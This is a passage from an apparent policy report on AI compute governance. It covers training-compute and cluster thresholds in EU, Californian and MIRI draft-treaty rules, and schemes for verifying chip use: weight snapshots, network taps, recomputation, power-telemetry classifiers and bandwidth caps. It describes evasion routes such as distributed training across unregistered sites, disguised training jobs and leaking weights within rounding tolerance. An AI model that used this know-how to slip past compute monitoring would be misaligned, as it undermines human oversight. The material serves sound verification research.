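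Other laws set thresholds for the developer. California and New York place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. The original RAISE Act instead required a frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so the cost test would have stopped covering such a run once the price fell below $1.42 per chip-hour. Revenue is easier to audit than cost, and a revenue test spares small companies. It would work poorly in an international agreement, since a government laboratory may have no revenue.

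Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission had not done so by July 2026, the date of the consolidated text. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but had not committed to changing it.

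By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would have to pass any change.

Whether to raise or lower a threshold is as contentious as when to revise it. The EU and California want to identify models at the frontier, so they have reason to raise the threshold as training runs grow, exempting older classes of model. An agreement meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower the threshold as methods improve, covering more civilian computing each time. Parties who agreed on 10^25 FLOP in the first year could easily disagree about whether the next figure should be 10^26 or 10^24.

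## The MIRI draft agreement: covering every large chip cluster

The most detailed draft treaty on AI compute would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that the political will for it does not yet exist and that most of its numbers are best guesses that need further study.

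They aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it can be done safely. They believe developers are not on course to make such a system share human aims, and that it could wipe out humanity. In their view, even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability, and that the plan would forgo useful technology, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A government that thought the danger much smaller would have little reason to accept these drawbacks, but it could still use the draft's definitions, because any limit on training must define the hardware and training runs it covers.

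Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft makes quantity alone the test for a breach, so a company that trained a translation model above the limits would be in breach whatever it intended.

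### A limit on clusters instead of a list of chips

Article II defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on a 28-nanometre process or newer. The 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing dates from about 2011, so the term covers the main processors in most phones and laptops. AI chips are the subset designed primarily for AI, and the definition "may also include" other hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose. A separate entry covers the equipment that makes, tests and packages AI chips.

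The MIRI draft agreement acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so it sets a threshold for the combined speed of a group of chips. Groups above the threshold need monitoring if the owner could configure them to train or run AI, regardless of who the owner is or how the manufacturer markets the chips. A bank, a university and a defence ministry with the same hardware have the same duty to declare it.

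The draft measures speed in H100-equivalents, based on total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in American export controls. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory. The speed threshold is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The cluster threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order was about 6,300 times higher.

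Chips belong to one networked cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in total;
- they work together on a task over a network.

Because one condition is enough, chips in the same building count together even if they have different owners and no cable connects them. If 20 customers each keep one H100 in a hosting firm's building, the firm has a covered cluster. The draft does not specify how close together chips must be, so two halls on one campus could count as one site or two. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" could even include unrelated chips on different continents. The intended meaning is clearly narrower, since one of the draft's examples is three eight-chip servers "residing in the same building", but a treaty would need to state that limit.

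### Sixteen chips and two years

The limit of 16 follows from the draft's three thresholds for training.

| Threshold | What it applies to | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Prohibition |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Prohibition |

The authors calculate how long a cluster just small enough to escape registration would need to reach these totals. They assume that it trains at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 is twice as fast as at 16 bits, and achieves 50% of its theoretical speed:

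- 16 × 1,978 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- 10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

An owner could therefore pass the monitored threshold in about a week without declaring any hardware. MIRI accepts this because models trained at that scale have so far seemed innocuous. Reaching the prohibited total would take two years, which MIRI considers impractical.

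The 16-chip limit is meant to prevent training runs of 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about two years. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, near the largest known when the draft appeared, would take them about 1,000 years, so the limit is far stricter than needed to prevent runs of that size. The draft uses the lower threshold to leave a margin, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods will make a 10^24 run more capable than it is today. The case for 16 chips is therefore only as strong as the case for 10^24. If negotiators chose 10^25 instead, a limit of 160 chips would give the same two years.

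The 10^23 threshold deals with models that already exist. The paper estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so an agreement could not stop people from using them, but it could prohibit large modifications. The draft does not specify whether the compute used in successive modifications is added together. A developer who trained an old model five times, using 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP each time, might claim that no single run had broken the rule. The EU counts compute cumulatively, so its rules would not allow that argument.

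The draft is firmer on numerical precision, counting operations either as performed or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever total is higher. Presumably a 32-bit operation would count as two and an 8-bit operation still as one, so a developer could not reduce the total by changing formats. But the draft's definition of a training run does not mention generating synthetic data, which the EU guidelines partly include.

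### The memory test

The draft originally limited only a cluster's speed. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on memory, for reasons set out in its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A chip's memory holds the model while the chip works on it, so the memory at a site affects how large a model the site can train. MIRI set the limit at 1,280 gigabytes (GB), the combined memory of 16 H100 chips with 80 GB each.

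The two tests can give different answers for the same chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) includes a product table that lists NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack with 72 chips, a 16-bit speed of 162,000 trillion FLOP/s and 13,824 GB of memory. Each chip therefore has about 2.3 times the speed of an H100 and 192 GB of memory. Seven of these chips would stay within the speed limit, at 15.9 H100-equivalents, but their 1,344 GB of memory would exceed the memory limit, so an owner could keep at most six without registering.

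| Chip | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Most chips allowed by speed | Most chips allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| GB200 rack, per chip | 2.3 | 192 GB | 7 | 6 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 32 GB | 17 | 40 |

The H20 shows why speed alone was a poor measure. It has more memory than an H100, but a limit on speed alone would have allowed over a hundred of them in one unregistered room. For Google's chip, which has little memory, the speed limit is stricter than the memory limit.

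A fixed threshold in gigabytes also covers clusters with fewer chips as manufacturers add memory to each chip. A common type of server holds eight chips, and eight of the GB200 generation already exceed the threshold. A university department with one such server would have a covered cluster, but a department with two older H100 servers would not.

### Training across many small sites

The draft agreement sets the network threshold at 25 Gbit/s on the assumption that training models over slower links is impractical. The threshold is also meant to be one that ordinary people would not exceed by accident. Almost no home or office has a 25 Gbit/s connection, while links in a modern AI data centre carry 400 Gbit/s or more.

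Newer methods weaken that assumption by letting groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated these methods and concluded that a well-funded developer could pass existing compute thresholds using many sites, each too small to require registration. The result is an extrapolation, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the draft's prohibited total, and the experiments behind most of the simulation's settings were much smaller.

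The draft would already prohibit such a network, because it counts chips that work together on a task as one cluster, however slow their connection. But this would be hard to prove. An inspector who finds a dozen chips in an office can measure their speed and memory on the spot, but whether they belong to a larger operation depends on what they have been computing and for whom. Unlike the draft's other tests, which concern the hardware itself, this one concerns how people use it, which brings back the problem that a hardware definition was supposed to avoid.

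The memory limit lowers the number of chips an owner may keep at an undeclared site. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites, each with equipment to maintain and technicians who might reveal them. The post announcing the change describes the loophole as closed. Rahman's paper is more cautious and probably closer to the truth. It treats limits on speed and memory as a way to raise the cost of evasion, and recommends combining them with chip registries, whistleblower protections and inspections of suspected sites.

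### Registering and moving the chips

The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. The register lists the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Parties update it at least every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, at home or abroad, and wait for the inspectorate's approval. In an emergency, they can move chips without waiting, but must give notice as soon as practicable. A defective chip counts as working until the inspectorate certifies its destruction, and owners may not salvage or resell the parts without permission.

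Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft includes consolidation, which means moving chips into fewer places. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move to a shared site, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Every declared site might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it.

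An appendix sets out a staged search that starts with the largest clusters. The times in the table are based on the same assumptions as the paper's calculation for 16 chips.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
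| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each detection target roughly matches the time a cluster of that size would need to finish a prohibited run. This follows the IAEA's principle of matching detection time to conversion time. The principle fails for the very largest clusters, which could finish within hours, so the plan depends on intelligence agencies knowing where those clusters are before the agreement starts.

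The appendix also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V requires parties to locate and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A state whose police found an undeclared cluster of 50 chips in the tenth month would meet the appendix's deadline but violate Article V. This matters because Article XII lets parties respond to violations with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

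### The example data centre under the draft

The unmarked data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents is 1,250 times the size of the smallest covered cluster. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it could reach the monitored threshold in 21 minutes and the prohibited threshold in 35 hours. The data centre could stay open, but inspectors would have continuous access to verify what its chips were doing.

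Its three customers would face the same limits on training. The chatbot company could keep answering questions with its existing model, however large, and could retrain that model with up to 10^23 FLOP. The defence contractor could do the same, although Article VII allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites. The weather service could run conventional simulations without a FLOP limit, because simulating the atmosphere does not adjust a model's parameters, but it would need approval to train an AI forecasting model with more than 10^22 FLOP.

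To get a training run approved, the party has to hand over the training code, give the inspectorate supervised access to all the training data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and agree in writing before the run begins, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. These duties apply above a low threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which takes about 2,800 H100-hours and would cost roughly $7,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. A French hospital that spent slightly more than that on a model to read X-rays would need the consent of two foreign governments. The draft agreement gives no estimate of how many such runs take place each year, and the inspectorate's workload would depend on that number.

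The technical body may authorise exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its Director-General considers safe. These exemptions can give smaller training runs a presumption of approval, or allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Purpose therefore helps determine who may exceed the limits, even though it is not part of the draft's hardware definition. Inspectors would have better evidence of purpose than inspectors had in German factories after 1918, because they could read the code and examine the data.

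### Chipmaking equipment and other upstream inputs

Article VI extends the agreement to the inputs used to make chips. Monitoring would begin at fabrication and cover high-bandwidth memory, processors, testing, packaging and assembly, so that each new chip was on record before it reached a buyer. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, could also cap annual world production to prevent any party from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

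The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer:

- AI chips sold to another party have a presumption of approval.
- Chipmaking equipment sold to another party has no such presumption and needs the Executive Council's unanimous consent.
- Either product sold to a country outside the agreement has a presumption of denial.

The draft agreement restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips because a factory can turn out new chips for many years, while each chip is useful for only a few. The MIRI paper raises the concern that a country could join, build a chip industry with its partners' help and then leave. Supplying only members also gives governments a reason to join.

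This article applies the 28-nanometre threshold. Parties may trade advanced non-AI chips freely among themselves, but selling them to a country outside the agreement requires authorisation and tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten find no export controls on non-AI chips in the other proposals. The MIRI draft expects monitoring production to cause little disruption, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. That is reasonable for production but much less so for exports, because the text does not specify whether selling a phone or a car counts as transferring the chips inside it. Read literally, it could require licences for a large part of the electronics trade with non-members.

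Taiwan complicates the scheme further, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. The MIRI paper cites Taiwan's position under nuclear safeguards: it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement might work for chips, although Beijing would have to accept that the agreement covered Taiwanese factories without Taiwan signing it.

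### How other drafts set the numbers

Three other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would set compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent frontier training runs above an agreed safety threshold. The other two proposals are by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

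| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Prohibits clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100) |
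| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000) |

The prohibited totals differ by a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman cites, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit of 10^27 would allow a run 15 times as large, while MIRI's limit would forbid one a sixtieth of the size. MIRI's limit would also forbid retraining DeepSeek's V3 from scratch. All four drafts are meant to prevent a catastrophe, so the gap mostly reflects different judgements, which compute measurements alone cannot settle, about how close current models are to causing one and how much margin to allow for better methods.

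MIRI's draft is less strict on cluster speed than the proposal by Miotti and colleagues. At 16-bit precision the example data centre runs at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, twice the speed at which they would prohibit a cluster. Aguirre would allow it under licence and MIRI under inspection. A speed limit slows every large training run and gives inspectors more time, but it also restricts companies that only run models for customers. MIRI's draft leaves large clusters in use and relies on monitoring to verify that nobody is training on them, so a monitoring failure would do more damage than under a speed limit.

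### What else the definitions cover

The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions". It adapts this definition from an American bill on whistleblowers and acknowledges that the wording may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers and image recognition. It defends some breadth by arguing that a ban limited to today's machine learning would encourage researchers to look for methods the wording doesn't cover. The vagueness does little harm in the rules on clusters and training runs because these have numerical limits, so a spellchecker trained with 10^18 FLOP, for example, would not need approval.

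Hardware is a greater source of unintended coverage. Article II lists graphics processors among AI chips and lacks the American exemption for gaming cards. An RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so 48 of them in one room exceed the speed limit. MIRI notes that individuals rarely own 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, and that nobody would exceed the limit with a few old games consoles. But 48 gaming cards cost about $77,000 at their launch price, and a large internet café could have that many, which would bring it under the agreement.

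The same problem arises with ordinary processors if they count as hardware that owners could repurpose. Suppose a server without AI chips performs 10 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. A web-hosting site with 1,600 such servers would be a covered cluster. The cluster limit makes the label "AI chip" less important, but drafters would still need a precise definition of it to exclude these sites, and the draft leaves that definition to an annex.

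The draft deliberately includes supercomputers. Article II lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, including machines that model the climate or the behaviour of materials. The exceptions in Article IV apply to training runs, so they would not exempt such a machine from registration, transfer notices or inspection. Article VII addresses this by letting inspectors use lighter checks where a cluster is unlikely to run AI. One option is to restrict the numerical precision at which chips can operate, since scientific simulations often need 32 or 64 bits while AI training mostly uses 16 or fewer. That would suit a traditional weather model better than a laboratory that combines simulation with machine learning, as many now do.

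### Who may change a definition

The technical body can propose new definitions. If delay would pose a security risk, its Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a change.

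This procedure could be far quicker than the chemical treaty's, but it gives other members very little say. They may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and the council's own amendments take effect as soon as its members agree. A country that objected could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable all its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. The MIRI draft agreement argues that any workable agreement needs both powers, that fewer decision-makers can act faster, and that the council could admit others.

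They also present the veto as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it can block tighter rules just as easily. If the Director-General lowered the cluster limit to eight chips after a breakthrough in training methods, either the United States or China could restore the limit of 16 a month later by withholding approval. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same emergency change again.

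The limit will probably need to be lowered more often than raised. The paper points out that if algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year, the size of cluster needing supervision will fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and below one after three, when inspectors would be tracking down individual chips. The paper gives this as its main reason for also prohibiting research into better training methods and faster AI chips, which it describes as normally a bad idea.

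Even they do not expect that prohibition to work completely. After corresponding with them, Rahman assumed that training methods would still improve by 50% a year under the agreement. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to a single H100 in about seven years to stay as strict as it is today, and the halt might last decades. The United States and China would have to agree to each reduction.

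## Checking what declared chips are used for

Under the MIRI draft, the example data centre could stay open only if inspectors could confirm, month after month, that nobody was training a prohibited model on its chips. They would have to do this without seeing the customers' data or the models' parameters (weights), because no operator would willingly hand either to a rival state.

Most designs rely on some form of compute accounting. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it, the verifier checks that the operator's declared jobs are real, then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The example data centre has 600,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator attributes 420,000 to the chatbot company, 90,000 to the weather service and 60,000 to the defence contractor, and reports the other 30,000 as idle. At 40% utilisation,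 a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 293,000 chip-days and could not fit into the idle time. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, takes about 29,300 and would just fit. The method also depends on reliable evidence that the declared jobs happened and used as much computing as the operator claims.

### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for gathering that evidence, and many later designs borrow from it. Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In the scheme's first step, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip at random moments and save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a piece of it.

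The operator would keep the snapshot, and the verifier would receive only its hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the data. Changing a single number in the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash. If the operator later produces a snapshot with the same hash, the verifier knows that the chip held those weights when it logged them.

A snapshot does not show how the weights came about, so the operator would also keep a training transcript. This contains the training data in order, the settings and full copies of the model saved at intervals. To test it, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the result is close enough to the declared one:

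‖declared weights − recomputed weights‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small rounding differences between machines. Both sides would run this test on a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connections, and the verifier would learn only whether the transcript passed. A genuine transcript would show how much computation, what data and what methods the run used.

Inspectors would still have to examine some chips physically, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its firmware. If a share q of the chips would incriminate the owner, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen chips does so is:

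P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and someone in the example data centre trains a model with twice that much compute. Shavit counts only snapshots from the second half of the run, because earlier ones show a model still within the limit. If the chips run at their full theoretical speed, the worst case for inspectors, the second half occupies 3,900 chips for a month, or 19.5% of the data centre's chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,900 chips will have logged at least one, so q is about 0.185. Inspecting 12 chips then gives a 91% chance of finding the run. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP and the run again used twice the limit, inspectors would need to inspect about 124 chips for a 90% chance.

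Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. To find a 10^25 FLOP violation within 30 days among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. By the same arithmetic, enforcing the MIRI draft's limit would take about 2,300 inspectors.

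The transcript test is the scheme's weak point, because Shavit left finding a provably secure version to future work and other researchers had already forged transcripts that passed earlier versions. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish a neural network from a climate simulation, so the weather service's chips might need an exemption. Many existing chips lack the security features the scheme requires.

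### Recording traffic and recomputing samples

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper that MIRI published in June, proposes gathering the evidence outside the chip. The paper argues that rival states cannot rule out sabotage in each other's advanced processors. It points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips. The design therefore gives each side its own computers and controls what passes between them with parts simple enough to inspect, such as glass fibre splitters. In principle, engineers could add it to existing data centres.

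A question sent to the chatbot company's model would arrive at a group of a few hundred chips whose only outside connections are monitored fibre links. Inspectors would check the cabling, while guards and sensors would monitor for other ways of communicating. If this physical boundary held, everything the chips sent out would have to pass through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link.

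The tap computes hashes of the question, the answer and all other traffic, without interpreting any of it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the tap's outgoing signal, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The verifier has a dated fingerprint of everything that crossed the boundary but knows nothing about its content. The operator stores the original data and declares which hashes belong to which job, and the verifier then has to test that declaration.

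Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must copy the matching data into an auditing environment, a few isolated racks inside the operator's own data centre. If the data are missing or give a different hash, the operator fails the check. If the hash matches, the verifier knows that these data crossed the link, but not yet that the declared model produced them.

Recomputation provides that proof. The racks hold at least three separate computer systems, one each from the operator, the verifier and a third party, and each system runs the question through the declared model again. In each, a fast machine does the arithmetic without being given the expected answer, and a much simpler, more secure machine compares the results. A match shows that the declared model and software produce this answer from this question.

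The three systems then apply the agreement's rules. They might check whether the job was training or inference, or whether the model was on an approved list. If their findings match, they release a minimal result, which for a compliant job could be just the hashes the verifier challenged. If their findings differ, they release nothing and an investigation begins.

Nuclear inspection has a precedent for this last step. A system called CIVET analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passes, which protects the weapon's design. A compute audit handles far more information, including whole models and customers' messages, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya therefore wants stricter protection for the auditing racks than for the rest of the building.

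Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, but say it still needs testing in practice. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at the higher speed, so the gap looks like an engineering problem. No one has measured an error rate for the whole design.

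### How many samples are enough

Random sampling reduces the amount of recomputation needed. The formula for inspecting chips also applies here, with q as the share of chip-time that the violation occupies and n as the number of random checks. The example data centre has 7.3 million chip-days in a year. The table gives the chance that at least one check lands on a prohibited run during that year, if the run achieves 40% utilisation.

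| Prohibited run | Share of the year's chip-time | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 4% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.4% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.04% | 4% | 33% | 98% |

A 95% chance of detecting a violation takes about 3 ÷ q checks, where q is the violation's share of the total computing. For a given share, the number of checks doesn't depend on how much computing the verifier monitors. But a 10^25 FLOP run would take up only 0.4% of the year in a data centre ten times as large, so detecting it there would take ten times as many checks.

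The table assumes that every check on the prohibited run exposes it. If a check works only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. The checks also have to sample chip-time rather than messages. A long training run may send far fewer messages out of the building than a chatbot does, so a random sample of messages would consist mostly of chatbot answers.

Sampling works well against an opponent who wants to appear compliant, because one failed check can expose a violation. But honest operators can fail checks too. If hardware faults caused one in 1,000 honest recomputations to fail, 1,000 checks would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya calls for the parties to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, but does not specify the procedure. Readers who commented on the draft saw this as one of its least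 developed parts, since a verifier used to false alarms may dismiss a real one.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing racks. These are mathematical proofs that a computation gave a certain result, which the verifier can check without seeing the data. They take a lot of computing to produce. Researchers needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips at that rate could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all of those passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests were in breach. A model 100 times as large would need about ten times as many chips for the same confidence. The calculation covers inference only, and the proofs do not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

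### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is useful only if an honest operator's results are repeatable. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. In a language model, this can change one word and then the rest of the answer.

A verifier can accept small differences between the original and recomputed results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this for customers who pay a company to fine-tune or run a model. The customer recomputes selected blocks of the work in a protected part of a processor and compares the hashes, allowing for legitimate rounding differences. This works on standard equipment, but rival states would worry about what an operator could do within the tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current methods leave about 0.1 bits of each output token unexplained. For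 200,000 chips at full output, that is about 40 million bits per second, enough in the worst case to send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. For the example data centre, with a tenth of the chips, it would take about 23 days.

An auditor could instead reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya would require operators to record the chip type, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. The auditor could then repeat the additions in the same order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference with Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

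Training is harder to check than inference, which is a serious gap for an agreement that limits training. One reader objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would break exact replay, and that operators would have to revalidate everything after each update. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give repeatable results under fixed conditions, but suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. Taps are also harder to use for training, because monitoring a run means either putting the whole cluster inside one boundary or tapping much faster internal links.

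### Telling training from inference

A verifier can use less compute by classifying the workload from physical signs, such as power use, instead of recomputing any of it. Unlike inference, training includes steps that correct the model's weights, and these steps use more energy and change the pattern of power use.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, using up to eight chips per run. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Both teams also disguised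 training jobs and tested their classifiers on kinds of disguise left out of the classifiers' training data.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | The chip itself | An external probe |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises | 92.2% on average, about 43% for the hardest | At least 99% for three of four, 48–88% for the other |

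Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect new ones. They also give 98.2% as the earlier study's average for unfamiliar disguises, but that figure is the study's overall accuracy. Its averages for unfamiliar disguises are 95.2%, or 92.2% with attacks aimed at the classifier itself.

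These results are good for small experiments but harder to use at scale, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook 3.06% of other jobs for training. If the example data centre ran only inference and the verifier classified each chip once a day, that rate would produce about 610 false alarms daily. Inspectors could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more training. Using the classifier to decide which jobs to recompute seems more promising. In the H200 tests, disguising training slowed it by between 28% and 69%.

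Built-in readings also pose a problem because they reach the verifier through equipment the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware would prevent tampering. An external probe avoids that assumption but needs physical access and probably constant supervision. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals, such as how long calculations and memory access take, that remain useful when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. These signals indicate how busy a chip is, which helps more with accounting than with identifying the job.

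Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference that all these classifiers depend on, because the model generates many attempts at a task before each weight update. Suppose the chips run at 10% of their theoretical speed while generating, because they wait for memory, and at 40% while training. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Generation then takes up 57% of the chip-time if the model trains on every token it generates, and 84% if it trains on only a quarter of them.

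During that time the chips are running inference. Developers can also assign generation and training to separate chips, in which case a perfect classifier would correctly label most of them as running inference. The work is part of a training run because its outputs later change the weights, which cannot be detected from a power reading. Neither team lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs, so their error rates do not cover it.

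A verifier could in principle check the process by recomputing it, because the attempts, scores and new weights all leave records. But one safeguard requires developers to commit to their training data before a run begins, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend it to a model that creates its data during training. An agreement could count the compute used to generate data towards the training total, but the verifier would still need to know which outputs the developer had trained on.

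Limiting bandwidth is a blunter method. Chips that train one model together have to exchange updates roughly as large as the model, while a chatbot sends out only text. Suppose the verifier divides the example data centre into groups of 200 chips and limits each group's outside link to 1 billion bits per second. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens per chip per second and about 200 bytes per token, so a group serving a chatbot would need 0.64 billion bits per second. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits, each full exchange of updates would take about 27 minutes, which would make ordinary training across groups impractical. A single group at 40% utilisation would need about 146 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and about four years to perform 10^25.

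A bandwidth limit would be less effective against newer training methods that exchange data less often. It would also do little to restrict the generating stage of reinforcement learning, because the outputs are the same kind of text that the link has to carry for customers. The limit would therefore work best to slow large runs while verifiers use other checks to look for them.

### Readiness, cost and time

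In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification. They intend each layer, once complete, to give largely independent assurance of compliance.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
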